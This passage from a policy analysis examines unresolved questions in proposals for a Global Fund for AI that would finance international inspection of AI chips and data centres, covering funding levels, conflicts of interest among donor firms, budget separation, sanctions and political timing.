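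### What the proposals leave open

A verification fund needs an obligation whose costs it can cover. The Bridgetown framework would not be a treaty, so a country could not calculate the extra cost of complying with it, and nobody could tell whether a grant had worked. Like adaptation finance, the Global Fund for AI could lack a common measure of success.

Governments have not decided whether one fund should pay both for spreading AI and for checking it. The Global Fund is supposed to respond to what recipients ask for, and most ministers would probably ask for chips before inspectors, because chips benefit their own citizens. Separate budgets would protect funding for inspectors but would not end the dispute. The IAEA has separate budgets for inspections and technical cooperation, and its members still argue about the balance between them.

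At the lowest suggested rate, 0.01%, platforms would have to donate on about US$540 billion of transactions to cover the US$53.8 million budget. That is a modest burden for the largest firms, but some of them have a conflict of interest, because they own data centres that inspectors would visit and could stop donating after an embarrassing report. A compulsory fee would avoid this, as long as the companies paying it had no seat on the committee.

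The proposals are also vague about voting, whether national institutions could receive money directly, and what happens when a recipient breaks the rules. The ozone fund stops grants to recipients that break its rules. Doing the same here could close the office that reports on the country's chips, so it would be better to first suspend the country's access to shared computing power and keep paying the inspectors.

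Guterres asked for the framework within a year, but he leaves office at the end of 2026. His successor will have to persuade governments to negotiate it and donors to pay for it.
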